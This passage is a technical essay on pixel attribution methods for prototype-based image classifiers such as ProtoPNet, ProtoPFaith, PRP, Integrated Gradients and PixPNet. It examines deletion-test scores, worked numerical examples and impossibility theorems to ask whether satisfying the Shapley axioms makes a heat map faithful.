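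The same number of evaluations, 32 for each of 50,176 pixels, would be enough for a method that satisfies all four axioms exactly. This method adds all the pixels one at a time in 32 random orders and averages the changes in distance. Each order satisfies the axioms on its own, as in the four-pixel example, and so does the average, as long as every model uses the same orders. Chen, Covert and colleagues list this method among the estimators that guarantee completeness.

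Its weakness is noise. If a pixel's effect varies between orders by ten times its average, the mean of 32 orders still has a typical error of almost twice that average. DASP's maps are probably smoother and may well be closer to the true Shapley values. But if the reason to replace ProtoPNet's heat map is to satisfy the axioms, only the noisy method of the two does so.

Treating blocks of pixels as players would reduce the noise, as Chen, Covert and colleagues recommend for images. A grid of 14 by 14 blocks has 196 players, so the same 1.6 million evaluations would cover 8,192 random orders. The axioms would then apply to blocks. The map would be about as coarse as ProtoPNet's, but each block's value would reflect the pixels in that block.

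### Accuracy and perturbation scores

Wolf and colleagues trained networks on photographs of 200 bird species (CUB-200-2011) and 120 dog breeds (Stanford Dogs), and on chest X-rays of either pneumonia or healthy lungs from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). For the birds and dogs, they used three standard encoders: ResNet50, ResNeXt50 and Wide-ResNet50. For the X-rays, they used a smaller ResNet and a ConvNet, which is the same network without skip connections. They trained each combination five times on different parts of the training data.

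To compare the two kinds of map, they used a deletion test on the photographs that supplied the prototypes. They replaced pixels with zero one at a time, starting with the one that the map ranked highest, and measured the distance to the prototype after every step. Their score, the area over the perturbation curve, is

AOPC = 1/(C + K + T − 1) × Σ [ s(original photograph) − s(photograph after t removals) ]

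where the sum runs over the C classes, the K prototypes in each class and the T removal steps. The first distance is always 0 because the photograph contains its own prototype. No later distance can be below 0, so the score can't be positive, and a more negative score means that the map found more influential pixels. Wolf and colleagues tested 100 random prototypes from each bird and dog network and all 14 from each X-ray network.

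The table reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the per-class accuracies on test images, and its standard deviation over the five training runs.

| Images and encoder | Balanced accuracy | Score, ProtoPNet map | Score, ProtoPFaith map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNeXt50 | 72.0 ± 0.6% | −0.000446 | −3.721 |
| Birds, ResNet50 | 69.8 ± 0.8% | −0.000223 | −2.848 |
| Birds, Wide-ResNet50 | 70.2 ± 0.7% | −0.000834 | −3.075 |
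| Dogs, ResNeXt50 | 83.4 ± 0.6% | −0.001767 | −1.851 |
| Dogs, ResNet50 | 80.4 ± 0.5% | −0.000516 | −3.012 |
| Dogs, Wide-ResNet50 | 84.0 ± 0.6% | −0.000717 | −3.006 |
| X-rays, ConvNet | 72.6 ± 10.8% | −0.001360 | −8.816 |
| X-rays, ResNet | 71.9 ± 5.2% | −0.000012 | −31.913 |

ProtoPFaith's score is larger than ProtoPNet's in every row, by a factor ranging from about 1,050 for dogs with ResNeXt50 to about 2.7 million for X-rays with ResNet.

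The formula sums C × K × T terms but divides by C + K + T, so the score isn't an average. If the code follows the formula, the score grows with the number of prototypes and steps, and comparisons between rows mean little. But the divisor cancels when we compare the two maps for one network, so it doesn't affect the ratios between them.

### Why is the gap so large?

A factor of 1,000 is hard to reconcile with the deletion tests of Xu-Darme and colleagues. They also masked the source photographs of ProtoPNet's prototypes. For birds with a ResNet-50 encoder, an average of 39% of the similarity remained with the enlarged map and 31% with PRP, their best method. Inverting the logarithm, with ε at 0.0001, gives squared distances of roughly 0.03 and 0.06, so masking with PRP's map raised the distance only about twice as much as masking with the enlarged map. The comparison is rough because the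 two experiments used differently trained networks and Xu-Darme and colleagues stopped after 2% of the pixels, but the discrepancy is too large to ignore.

For the X-rays, using zero as the replacement value probably explains much of it. Wolf and colleagues observe that ProtoPNet's maps for these networks mostly highlight the background, which in an X-ray is often black. Replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so a map that highlights the background will score close to zero whether or not the network relies on the background being dark.

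The same choice favours ProtoPFaith. A pixel equal to the baseline gets a Shapley value of exactly zero, so ProtoPFaith's maps cannot highlight black background. The fact that they stay within the torso is therefore weak evidence that the network used that region. The deletion test also replaces pixels with zero, the value that the attributions use for absence. Matching the two is legitimate, since both measure the effect of setting a pixel to zero, but the test can't show whether zero was a sensible choice.

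The birds and dogs need another explanation, because a natural background is rarely uniform grey. The arrangement of the deleted pixels is a likely factor. The brightest pixels of an enlarged map form one smooth patch, so deleting them leaves a small grey spot. ProtoPFaith's brightest pixels are scattered, so deleting the same number leaves grey specks all over the photograph. Convolutional networks tend to be very sensitive to such fine noise, and even randomly placed specks could raise the distance a great deal. Wolf and colleagues don't report a score for randomly chosen pixels, which would show how much of the effect comes from scattering alone.

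The number of steps would also matter, but they don't report it. If the test stopped after a few hundred pixels, the grey spot would still be smaller than one latent position, which covers 1,024 pixels.

Wolf and colleagues also compared ProtoPFaith only with the enlarged map. They did not test Integrated Gradients, which satisfies the same four axioms and needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations instead of 1.6 million evaluations, or SmoothGrad and PRP, which Xu-Darme and colleagues had already applied to ProtoPNet. The scores show that ProtoPFaith finds more influential pixels than the enlarged map does, but not that Shapley values, or DASP in particular, are needed to do so.

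### A collapsed network

One of the X-ray networks with the ResNet encoder had a balanced accuracy of 79.8%, yet it had learned only three different prototypes, one for one class and two for the other. The other 11 of its 14 prototypes were duplicates. Many prototypes in the bird and dog networks were also duplicates. Nothing in ProtoPNet's training keeps prototypes of the same class apart, and the last layer can add up the weights of identical ones, so duplicates need not lower accuracy.

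Wolf and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the collapsed network in a clinic, and that only a case-based design could have revealed the problem. The design deserves credit for revealing it, but the heat maps weren't needed, since comparing the prototype vectors with one another is enough to find duplicates.

They also suggest that duplicates explain why the gap between the two scores was largest for this encoder. If a network has seven copies of one prototype, both maps repeat seven times and both scores are multiplied by seven. That widens the difference between the scores but leaves their ratio of 2.7 million unchanged. A black background explains the ratio better.

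### Maps that cover most of the picture

ProtoPFaith's maps look very different from ProtoPNet's. Most of the bird maps highlight the head and body, but also large parts of the background. The dog maps emphasise the fur around the face. The X-ray maps show the lungs, heart and spine, and some leave out the ribs in front of the lungs, which Wolf and colleagues see as useful when ribs hide signs of disease.

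The highlighted pixels are spread so widely that the software can no longer crop a small picture to show what a prototype stands for. ProtoPNet loses its original appeal, which was that it could explain a decision by showing that this head looks like that head. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their maps are harder to interpret, but argue that the maps are faithful and that the prototypes do draw on most of the photograph.

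That conclusion depends on the approximation being good, and a diffuse map could have other causes. Even exact Shapley values can give credit to latent positions that don't match best in the complete photograph. DASP's independence assumption may increase that credit by overstating how often these positions match best.

Xu-Darme and colleagues found that deleting fewer than 2% of the pixels eliminated most of the similarity score in ProtoPNet with ResNet-50. A small region can therefore have a large influence, which a map spread over the whole photograph may not show.

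ProtoPFaith can produce compact maps, as it did for the X-ray ConvNet, where most pixels had little effect. DASP's variances may be more accurate for the ConvNet because it has no skip connections, but its images and training also differed, and one example can't show which difference made the map compact. Comparing DASP's map with a sampled one for the same photograph would show whether the spread comes from the network or the approximation.

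About a year after ProtoPFaith appeared, Wolf and colleagues themselves wrote in *SIC* that approximation methods introduce errors for inputs as large as images. There they built a new kind of network whose pixel contributions can be read off without estimating Shapley values, rather than developing ProtoPFaith further.

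## What other ways are there to explain a prototype match faithfully?

ProtoPFaith takes about 90 minutes per photograph and can still violate two of the axioms. Prototypical Relevance Propagation and Integrated Gradients are much faster, and both can explain an already trained ProtoPNet. Other researchers have changed the network so that a prototype can match only a small part of the photograph, or stopped assigning credit to pixels.

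### Prototypical Relevance Propagation

In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to ProtoPNet and called the method PRP. PRP takes one prototype's similarity score as the relevance to distribute and starts by assigning all of it to the latent position with the highest similarity.

PRP's own contribution is the next step, which divides this relevance R among the 128 numbers in the latent vector. If d_c = (z_c − p_c)² is the squared difference between the c-th number and the prototype's, its share is

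R_c = R × γ_c / (Σₖ γₖ + ε), where γ_c = 1 / (d_c + ε)

The numbers closest to the prototype's get the most relevance. In the convolutional layers below, relevance goes only to inputs that contributed positively, in proportion to their contribution. A special rule handles the pixels.

PRP solves two problems from earlier sections. A gradient map is blank for the photograph that supplied the prototype, but PRP gives each of the 128 numbers an equal share there. In the nine-pixel network, PRP assigns the whole score of 9.210 to the correct pixel, the top-left one, even if we move the weight in the second layer.

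The similarity layer conserves relevance almost perfectly because ε is 0.0001. But completeness requires the attributions to sum to the score's rise above the baseline, and that rise is 8.517 in this network. PRP also distributes the 0.693 that a black image would have scored. Choosing another baseline can't remove the discrepancy, because the logarithmic similarity is positive for every image.

The dummy axiom can fail as well. Suppose the latent vector has two numbers, and a bright pixel x₁ affects only the first, which the network computes as 0.5 + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁) with two separate units. This number is always 0.5, in the prototype too, so x₁ is a dummy. If the second number is 0.8 and the prototype's is 0.9, the squared differences are 0 and 0.01, so γ is 10,000 for the first number and 99 for the second, and the constant number receives 99% of the relevance. The rule for positive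 contributions passes this relevance to x₁ because it leaves out the unit that cancels x₁'s effect. If the constant came from a bias alone, its relevance would never reach the image, and conservation would fail instead.

Sensitivity fails when a match depends on a pixel being bright but the weight on it is negative. Suppose a hidden unit copies a pixel x, the next layer computes 1 − x, and the prototype is 0. A white pixel matches the prototype perfectly, which raises the score by 8.517 from the black baseline. But PRP assigns the pixel zero relevance because its only contribution is negative.

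These are constructed cases, and PRP has been useful in practice. Gautam and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on traffic signs after adding a yellow square to every stop sign. The network recognised every stop sign with a square but only 6.5% of those without one. The enlarged heat maps suggested that two of the ten stop-sign prototypes had partly learned the square. Removing those two cut accuracy on signs with squares to 21.6%, but retraining the last layer raised it to 88.8%. The other prototypes must therefore also have carried information about the square, although their heat maps didn't show it.

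In a second network, only half of the training stop signs had a square. PRP's maps showed all ten prototypes responding to the square, some of them weakly. Removing the two prototypes that the enlarged maps linked to the square left accuracy on signs with squares at 100%. PRP also beat the enlarged map in the deletion tests of Xu-Darme and colleagues.

### Integrated Gradients on the similarity score

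Integrated Gradients doesn't need a rule for the similarity layer, because it treats the whole similarity score as a function of the pixels:

F(x) = max over positions u of log( (d_u(x) + 1) / (d_u(x) + ε) )

The proofs of linearity, dummy, completeness and sensitivity work for this function as they do for a class score, if the gradient exists almost everywhere along the line. The sum of the prototypes' maps, weighted by the last layer's weights, is the map for the class score. Shuffling the latent positions doesn't change the maps, because F stays the same.

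In the nine-pixel network, the top-left pixel gets exactly 8.517 and the others get 0. A computer has to approximate the integral, though, and the logarithm makes this harder because half of the final score of 9.210 arises in the last tenth of the fade. Averaging the gradient at 20 evenly spaced points, the last of which is the image itself, gives 6.33, about a quarter too little. Using 300 points gives 8.50. Completeness makes such errors easy to detect because computing the correct total takes only two runs of the network.

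*Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), which compares the same methods as Xu-Darme and colleagues, leaves out Integrated Gradients on the ground that it is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU-based networks. This holds for a ReLU network without biases and with a black baseline, because the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the image. It fails for a similarity score, since squaring the distance and taking the logarithm make the gradient vary. In the nine-pixel network, gradient times input assigns 0 to the pixel to which Integrated Gradients assigns 8.517.

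### What the maximum does to the gradient

At each moment of the fade, only the position that matches best passes a gradient back to the pixels. When another position becomes the best match, the score stays continuous but the credit switches to other pixels. The final attribution can therefore include pixels from a position that matched best only while the image was dim.

Suppose there are two latent positions, each a copy of one pixel, and the prototype is 0.5. In the image, x₁ is 0.5 and x₂ is 1, and the baseline is black. The first position matches the prototype perfectly. The second has a squared distance of 0.25, the same as a black pixel, so switching x₂ on never changes the match, and the Shapley value assigns all the credit to x₁.

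On the straight line, x₂ brightens twice as fast as x₁. Halfway along, x₂ reaches 0.5 and matches the prototype perfectly. It remains the closer match until two thirds of the way, when both positions have a squared distance of 0.028. Integrated Gradients therefore attributes to x₂ the drop in the smallest distance from 0.25 to 0.028, which is 89% of the total. If we explain the logarithmic similarity instead, x₂ gets only 26%, because this similarity rises most steeply near a perfect match. All of these attributions satisfy the four axioms.

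One way to avoid such credit is to find the winning position in the actual image and explain only the similarity there, as Xu-Darme and colleagues did when they used SmoothGrad and PRP to attribute the score to pixels. In the example, x₁ would then get all the credit. But completeness can fail, because the attributions would add up to the change in similarity at that position, which can differ from the change in the score. Sensitivity can fail too, because if changing one pixel creates a better match elsewhere, the score changes but the similarity at that position may not.

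How often the winner changes in a trained ProtoPNet is an open question. Some evidence from ordinary classifiers suggests that the latent vectors get close to their final values well before full brightness. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) dimmed 30 photographs and recorded the activations of Inception, a standard image classifier. In the deepest layer examined, the cosine distance to the activations at full brightness was below 0.01 once the brightness exceeded 60%. For vectors of length 1, that is a squared distance below 0.02. However, the logarithmic similarity at 0.02 is only 3.9, so a perfect match would still gain more than half of its score as the distance fell from 0.02 to zero.

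Integrated Gradients is also fast. If one gradient takes about as long as three runs of the network, 300 gradients would take a few seconds, whereas DASP takes 90 minutes. The logarithm that ProtoPFaith removes can also stay in the network.

The closest published use is on text. A Siamese encoder turns two texts into vectors and compares them, much as ProtoPNet compares an image with a training patch. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) integrates along two lines at once, one for each text, and obtains a credit for every pair of features. With texts a and b and reference inputs r_a and r_b, the credits add up to

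f(a, b) − f(a, r_b) − f(r_a, b) + f(r_a, r_b)

The last three terms vanish if the references have zero similarity to everything. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), one version of the method guarantees that the credits sum exactly to the similarity score but requires fine-tuning the model. An approximate version works with any existing model.

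Applying this to a prototype could show which part of the test photograph matched which part of the training photograph, which two separate heat maps can't do. There would be about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, which is far too many, but pairs of larger patches would be manageable. The four-term formula also cancels everything that depends on only one of the two images, so for ProtoPNet's squared distance, the credits would account for the interaction between the two vectors but not the whole distance.

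### Limiting the receptive field

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* changes the encoder instead of the attribution method. Its network, PixPNet, uses a standard encoder cut off early enough that each latent position depends on only part of the image. An algorithm computes each position's exact receptive field from the architecture. To choose where to cut, the researchers trained several encoders on a small subset of ImageNet and compared their accuracy with the size of their receptive fields.

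PixPNet also measures cosine distance and replaces the last layer with a plain sum of a class's 10 similarity scores. Explaining a class score then takes 10 numbers, while ProtoPNet needs 4,000 (2,000 similarities and 2,000 weights).

Its heat map starts at zero everywhere. Each latent position gives its similarity to every pixel in its receptive field, and a pixel in several fields keeps the highest value. To test the map, the researchers started from a random image and restored the original pixels in order from highest value to lowest. The last three columns of the table show the percentage of pixels they had to restore before the similarity score recovered, so lower is better. The existing code for PRP works only with ResNets.

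| Encoder, last layer kept | Mean receptive field | Accuracy on birds | PixPNet map | Enlarged map | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% | – |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% | – |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% | – |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% | – |
| ResNet-18, second block | 15.4% | 57.2% | 4.1% | 96.8% | 25.4% |
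| ResNet-50, third block | 69.8% | 76.6% | 72.8% | 97.8% | 100.0% |

Much of PixPNet's advantage follows from its design. The first pixels restored make up the whole receptive field of the best match, so restoring them also restores the match. PRP did far better than the enlarged map with ResNet-18 but slightly worse with ResNet-50, so its success in other tests may not carry over to every network.

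Reducing the mean receptive field from 70.4% to 9.7% of the image, roughly a square of 70 by 70 pixels, lowers accuracy moderately, by about five percentage points. ProtoPNet's best published accuracy on the same birds is 80.2%, but for photographs cropped to the bird, while PixPNet used uncropped ones. PixPNet's best result, 81.8%, came from an encoder whose mean receptive field was 100% of the image. That encoder does not limit the receptive field, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that PixPNet is the only prototype network that truly localises to object parts.

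A small receptive field limits the dummy error, because pixels outside the winning position's field cannot affect the winning latent vector. An explanation that highlights only that field can wrongly credit at most the pixels inside it, about 4,900 of 50,176 for an average field in the smallest network. Changing pixels outside the field can raise the score by creating a better match elsewhere but cannot lower it, so an attack like the one that reduced ProtoPNet's similarity by nearly a quarter would be impossible.

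Inside the field, however, every pixel gets the same value whatever its influence. The nine-pixel network is the extreme case because its architecture allows every pixel to affect every latent position. With ProtoPNet's similarity, PixPNet's rule would give 9.210 to each of the nine pixels, although eight are dummies. The values would add up to 82.9, but the score rose by only 8.517. Completeness would require knowing how much each pixel contributed, and the field shows only which pixels could have contributed. The two approaches can be combined. Integrated Gradients on PixPNet's similarity score would be complete and would give zero to any pixel outside the fields that score highest at some point in the fade.

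The full map does satisfy sensitivity, but only because every pixel in any receptive field gets a positive value.

### Other changes to the network

Cutting the network off early doesn't work for vision transformers, because self-attention connects every patch to every other from the first block. Tomczyk and colleagues' network, IsoPartFormer, instead encodes six parts of the object separately. It has one term for each part and one for each of the 15 pairs of parts, and the class score is the exact sum of these 21 terms. Each term is zero for a perfect match and negative otherwise, so the terms measure how far the image falls short of the class's prototypes rather than its gain over a baseline.

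Tomczyk and colleagues say that every term depends only on the patches it is credited to. This is true if the division into parts is fixed, but the division comes from features of the whole image. The network also weights each part by its share of the object's area. A pixel in the tail could therefore affect the head's term by changing where the parts begin and end.

SIC, the later network by Wolf and colleagues, uses B-cos layers. In the version they trained, each of these layers multiplies each weighted sum by the absolute cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. For an image x, the whole network is then equivalent to multiplying x by a matrix W(x), and a feature's attribution is its entry in W(x) times its value. The attributions add up to the output by construction.

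The proof that SIC satisfies all the axioms treats W(x) as fixed, although it changes with the image. For example, a single B-cos unit with weights (0, 1) outputs 1 for the input (0, 1) and 0.707 for (1, 1), because raising x₁ turns the input away from the weights. Yet x₁ gets an attribution of zero in both cases because its weight is zero, so sensitivity fails. This failure can't occur with a baseline of all zeros, but SIC represents each pixel by its three colour values and their inverses, so no image corresponds to that baseline.

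SIC reached 83.5% on the dog photographs, compared with 87.2% for an ordinary network with the same encoder, and came within a point of the ordinary network on chest X-rays. It compares one vector for the whole image with vectors from three training images per class, so unlike ProtoPNet, it doesn't compare individual parts.

### Conditions that guarantee the class

The remaining approach explains a prediction through facts about the latent vectors, without attributing anything to pixels. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) look for a set of these facts that guarantees the predicted class, which they call an abductive latent explanation.

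Their example distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes. The last two columns give the similarity scores for two images.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
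| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first image scores 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 for emperor and 5 + 80 + 30 = 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. If ProtoPNet shows only the strongest match, its explanation is that the royal beak scored 8, which implies that no other prototype scored higher. The second image also fits this explanation, but it scores 60 + 70 + 7 = 137 for emperor and still 115 for royal, so the network predicts an emperor penguin.

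Soria and colleagues build a sufficient explanation by adding the next strongest prototype until no other class can win. After each step, the unlisted prototypes can score anything from 0 to the lowest listed score, and the algorithm assumes the values that most favour a rival class. If the explanation lists only the royal beak, the other scores can be as high as 8, and emperor could win by 216 to 120. Adding the emperor neck patch, which scored 3, limits the remaining scores to 3. Emperor can then reach at most 30 + 30 + 21 = 81, while royal has at least 80 + 15 = 95. These two prototypes are therefore enough, and the second helps because its low score limits the unlisted ones.

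The other algorithms also use the positions of the prototypes in latent space. If a latent vector is 1 away from one prototype, and a second prototype is 5 away from the first, the vector must be between 4 and 6 away from the second, so its similarity to the second can't exceed 0.061. Distances to several prototypes confine the vector to the intersection of several spheres, which gives tighter limits. These algorithms list pairs of a latent position and a prototype, then delete every pair that isn't necessary for the guarantee.

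In trained ProtoPNets, the explanations were much longer than in the example. For birds, the guarantee required 217 prototypes on average when the prediction was correct and 352 when it was wrong. For cars, the averages were 12 and 141. Ten prototypes were enough on average only for handwritten digits. With the first of the spatial methods, wrong predictions on birds required all 98,000 pairs.

Soria and colleagues conclude that prototype networks need many components to justify a decision. The explanations are long partly because the limits are cautious and allow combinations of scores that may not occur in any real image. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to other designs and shows that explanation length can differ greatly between limits for the same network. A ProtoPNet trained on flowers needed 5,273 pairs with the distance rule and 675 with spheres.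 The number also depends on the design. For birds, ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on average and PIP-Net only 18, which Soria and colleagues attribute to PIP-Net's sparse, non-negative last layer. The sphere method took about 40 minutes per bird photograph for ProtoPNet and exceeded the time limit for two other designs.

The four axioms don't apply directly, because the method returns a list of facts rather than dividing credit. It guarantees sufficiency, which none of the axioms requires. The version that adds prototypes by strength can violate a counterpart of the dummy axiom. For example, if the penguin network had a snow prototype with a weight of zero for both classes and a score of 9, the explanation would have to list it first. The guarantee also covers only latent positions, not where to draw them on the photograph, so it doesn't correct the heat map's errors.

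Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, also work at the level of prototypes, in networks that classify text. Their "axiomatic approach" uses two conditions unrelated to Shapley's. An explanation must include the prototypes that contributed most to the prediction, and the text shown for a prototype must correspond to the vector the network uses. Existing models broke the first condition by ranking prototypes by similarity and ignoring the weights. They broke the second by showing the nearest training text without moving the prototype to it.

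The remedy, Faithful Alignment, ranks prototypes by weight times similarity, makes all the weights positive, and replaces each prototype with its nearest training example. ProtoPNet already does the last step. Average accuracy rose by 0.7 and 0.6 points for two of the three designs tested and fell by 2.9 points for the third, ProtoTex. Koulogeorge and colleagues call the losses minor, but ProtoTex's accuracy on one task fell from 77.6% to 63.1%.

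## Does satisfying the axioms make an explanation faithful?

Wolf and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it satisfies every axiom on their list, whereas the word ordinarily means that the explanation agrees with what the model computes. The axioms rule out some false explanations, but a heat map can satisfy all four and still mislead a user about what would happen if the photograph changed.

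### Errors that the axioms rule out

Each axiom prevents a particular mistake in reading a map. If a map satisfies dummy, a nonzero value means that the pixel can affect the score on some image. With completeness, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain, each value is the pixel's share of the change in output between the baseline and the image, and its sign shows whether the pixel raised or lowered the output. Linearity makes the map scale with the output and lets us add up prototype maps to explain a class score. Sensitivity ensures that a pixel gets a nonzero value when it alone changed the output.

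Whether an explanation needs these properties depends on what it is supposed to show. A heat map that only marks the best match, such as ProtoPNet's, needn't satisfy completeness, but any map that is supposed to show which pixels produced a score should satisfy the dummy axiom.

An explanation can satisfy all four axioms without being faithful. Adding the pixels in one fixed order satisfies them, but can give all the credit to one of two equally important pixels. Requiring symmetry excludes that method, but the remaining methods still lose information. In the earlier comparison with occlusion, each pixel had a Shapley value of 1/2 for both the product x₁x₂ and the maximum max(x₁, x₂). Any complete and symmetric method must give these same values, even though the product requires both pixels and the maximum requires only one.

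*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) contrasts Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets, the smallest sets of features that are enough for a prediction, and treats both as valid ground truths. The subsets do distinguish the two functions, because the product has one, {x₁, x₂}, and the maximum has two, {x₁} and {x₂}.

### The baseline is part of the question

For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives different attributions from different baselines. From (0, 0), both pixels rise together from 0 to 1, so each has an average gradient of 1/2 and an attribution of 1/2. From (1, 0), x₁ doesn't change and gets 0, while x₂ rises from 0 to 1 with a gradient of 1 and gets 1. Shapley values change in the same way. The output rises from 0 to 1 in both cases, so both sets of attributions satisfy completeness, and completeness can't be used to choose between them.

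Sundararajan and Najmi regard a map's dependence on the baseline as useful because the baseline sets the context of the explanation, although a critic could say that such a map describes the choice of baseline as much as the network. If a bank refuses someone a loan, a baseline with the applicant's own age gives age an attribution of zero. The explanation then covers only what the applicant can change, such as getting a high-school diploma. Likewise, the attributions (0, 1) correctly explain why (1, 1) scores higher than (1, 0).

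This reply works when the user has a comparison in mind. Sundararajan and Najmi concede that choosing a baseline takes effort and that sometimes no choice is obvious. They then suggest averaging the attributions over baselines drawn from a distribution, which preserves dummy and linearity.

Black is a common baseline for photographs but seldom a natural one. It gives black pixels no credit and puts dark ones at a disadvantage. With Integrated Gradients, a pixel of brightness 0.05 needs an average gradient 20 times as large as a white pixel's to get the same attribution. If a prototype stands for the black wing of a crow, the credit has to go to pixels that aren't black, such as glints on the feathers or the sky behind them. Healthy lungs also look dark on an X-ray, so a map with a black baseline tends to understate the evidence that a lung is healthy.

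A white baseline gives zero attribution to white pixels instead of black ones. Averaging the maps from the two baselines can still leave some pixels with zero. If the score contains a term wx for a pixel of brightness x, where black is 0 and white is 1, the black baseline gives the pixel wx and the white one gives it w(x − 1). The average is w(x − ½), so a mid-grey pixel gets zero. Sarpong and Commey mention a blurred copy of the photograph as another possible baseline, but it gives little attribution to smooth areas because blurring barely changes them. All of these methods satisfy the axioms, which hold for any baseline, so the axioms can't help anyone choose one.

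### Images unlike any in the training data

Shapley values also depend on how the network responds to partly erased photographs. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that, with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients passes through darker versions of the photograph, whereas Shapley values require less realistic mixtures of original and black pixels. Shapley values give every coalition size the same weight, so about 80% of the weight falls on images missing between 10% and 90% of the pixels other than the one being scored. The network has never trained on such images, so its outputs for them may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary photographs.

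One alternative is to average the network's output over training examples that match the visible features. This avoids artificial mixtures, but as an earlier example showed, it can give nonzero attributions to features the network doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression that didn't use seven of its ten features. The averaging method gave those seven nonzero attributions, while Shapley values with a baseline gave them zero.

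The averaging method also fails when data are sparse. If no other training example shares any of the input's values, the first feature to join a coalition identifies the input and gets the entire difference. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. Photographs would come close to this case, since the exact colours of a few pixels usually identify one.

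Sundararajan and Najmi say that the averaging method also breaks linearity, but their example doesn't show this. It uses the same data as their earlier example, in which a model computed b² and ignored a. When b is the only feature, it gets an attribution of 22.5 for the model b². In the model b² + a, it gets 13.25. But when both features are included in every calculation, b gets 11.25 for b² and 2 for a, which add up to 13.25, as linearity requires. The example shows instead that the method breaks a different rule, that each feature in a sum of one-feature terms should get what it would get for its own term alone.

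### What an attribution can't tell you about small changes

That rule is one of two conditions in a theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They call it linearity, and the other condition is completeness. The usual linearity, dummy and completeness axioms together imply their version of linearity. The usual linearity axiom splits the attribution into one part for each term, dummy removes the parts for terms that don't involve the feature, and completeness fixes the part that remains. The theorem therefore applies to Integrated Gradients and to Shapley values with a baseline.

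It concerns users who want to know how the output would respond if one feature changed a little. Suppose that a pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and the baseline is 0. Three models that use only this pixel show the difficulty:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Attribution | Effect of brightening the pixel slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Output rises |
| 1.5x up to x = 0.4, then 1 − x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Output falls |
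| 1.25x up to x = 0.4, then 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No change |

Completeness fixes the attribution at 0.5 in all three cases, because the single pixel must account for the whole change in output. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell whether brightening the pixel would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so they distinguish the three models.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any attribution value and any behaviour near the image. A test that uses only the attributions to tell two possible behaviours apart has a worst-case probability of recognising each one correctly. For a complete and linear method, these two probabilities add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin already achieves.

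The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously and that at least some of the baseline values lie outside the range of changes the user cares about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size are usually rich enough, but linear models are not, and their attributions do reveal the effect of a change.

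The theorem applies to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, which means finding out whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the result. The other is checking for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A zero attribution for the watermark doesn't guarantee that changing it would leave the output unchanged.

Prototype distances give a simple example of the first problem. If the squared distance is (x − 0.3)² and the pixel again has a brightness of 0.5 and a baseline of 0, the squared distance falls from 0.09 to 0.04. The pixel therefore has an attribution of −0.05 and counts as evidence for the match, even though brightening it further would make the match worse.

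This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead people about trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average result for the models axⁿ − x, where a follows a standard normal distribution. They conclude that at x = 1, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of the models. The printed result omits a condition on the average baseline value. The range is correct if that average is zero, but for n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the signs disagree for only about 2% of the models.

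The experiments covered five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. For both uses, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they were also close to guessing on images. The image results are therefore weak evidence against completeness in particular. The test also differs from how people use heat maps, because it changed one pixel at a time by at most 10% of its range, while users usually care about regions.

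Integrated Gradients satisfies all four axioms, and the theorem is consistent with that. It shows that satisfying them isn't enough to answer certain questions, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. A complete attribution still divides the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline, as it was designed to.

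Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing how a change to the input affects a model's output by making the change and running the model. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five random trials have at least a 92% chance of detecting such an effect and never raise a false alarm. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and ten pixels together require roughly 20,000. For a watermark, a simple first check is to paint over it and run the network again.

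*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different theorem, checked by computer: when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking has no sum, so completeness here must mean that it orders every pair of features. The proof relies on equally good models that rank two features in opposite ways. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them. This matters to someone who retrains a network and expects the same explanation, but it doesn't prevent anyone from explaining one fixed network correctly.

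### Regions instead of pixels

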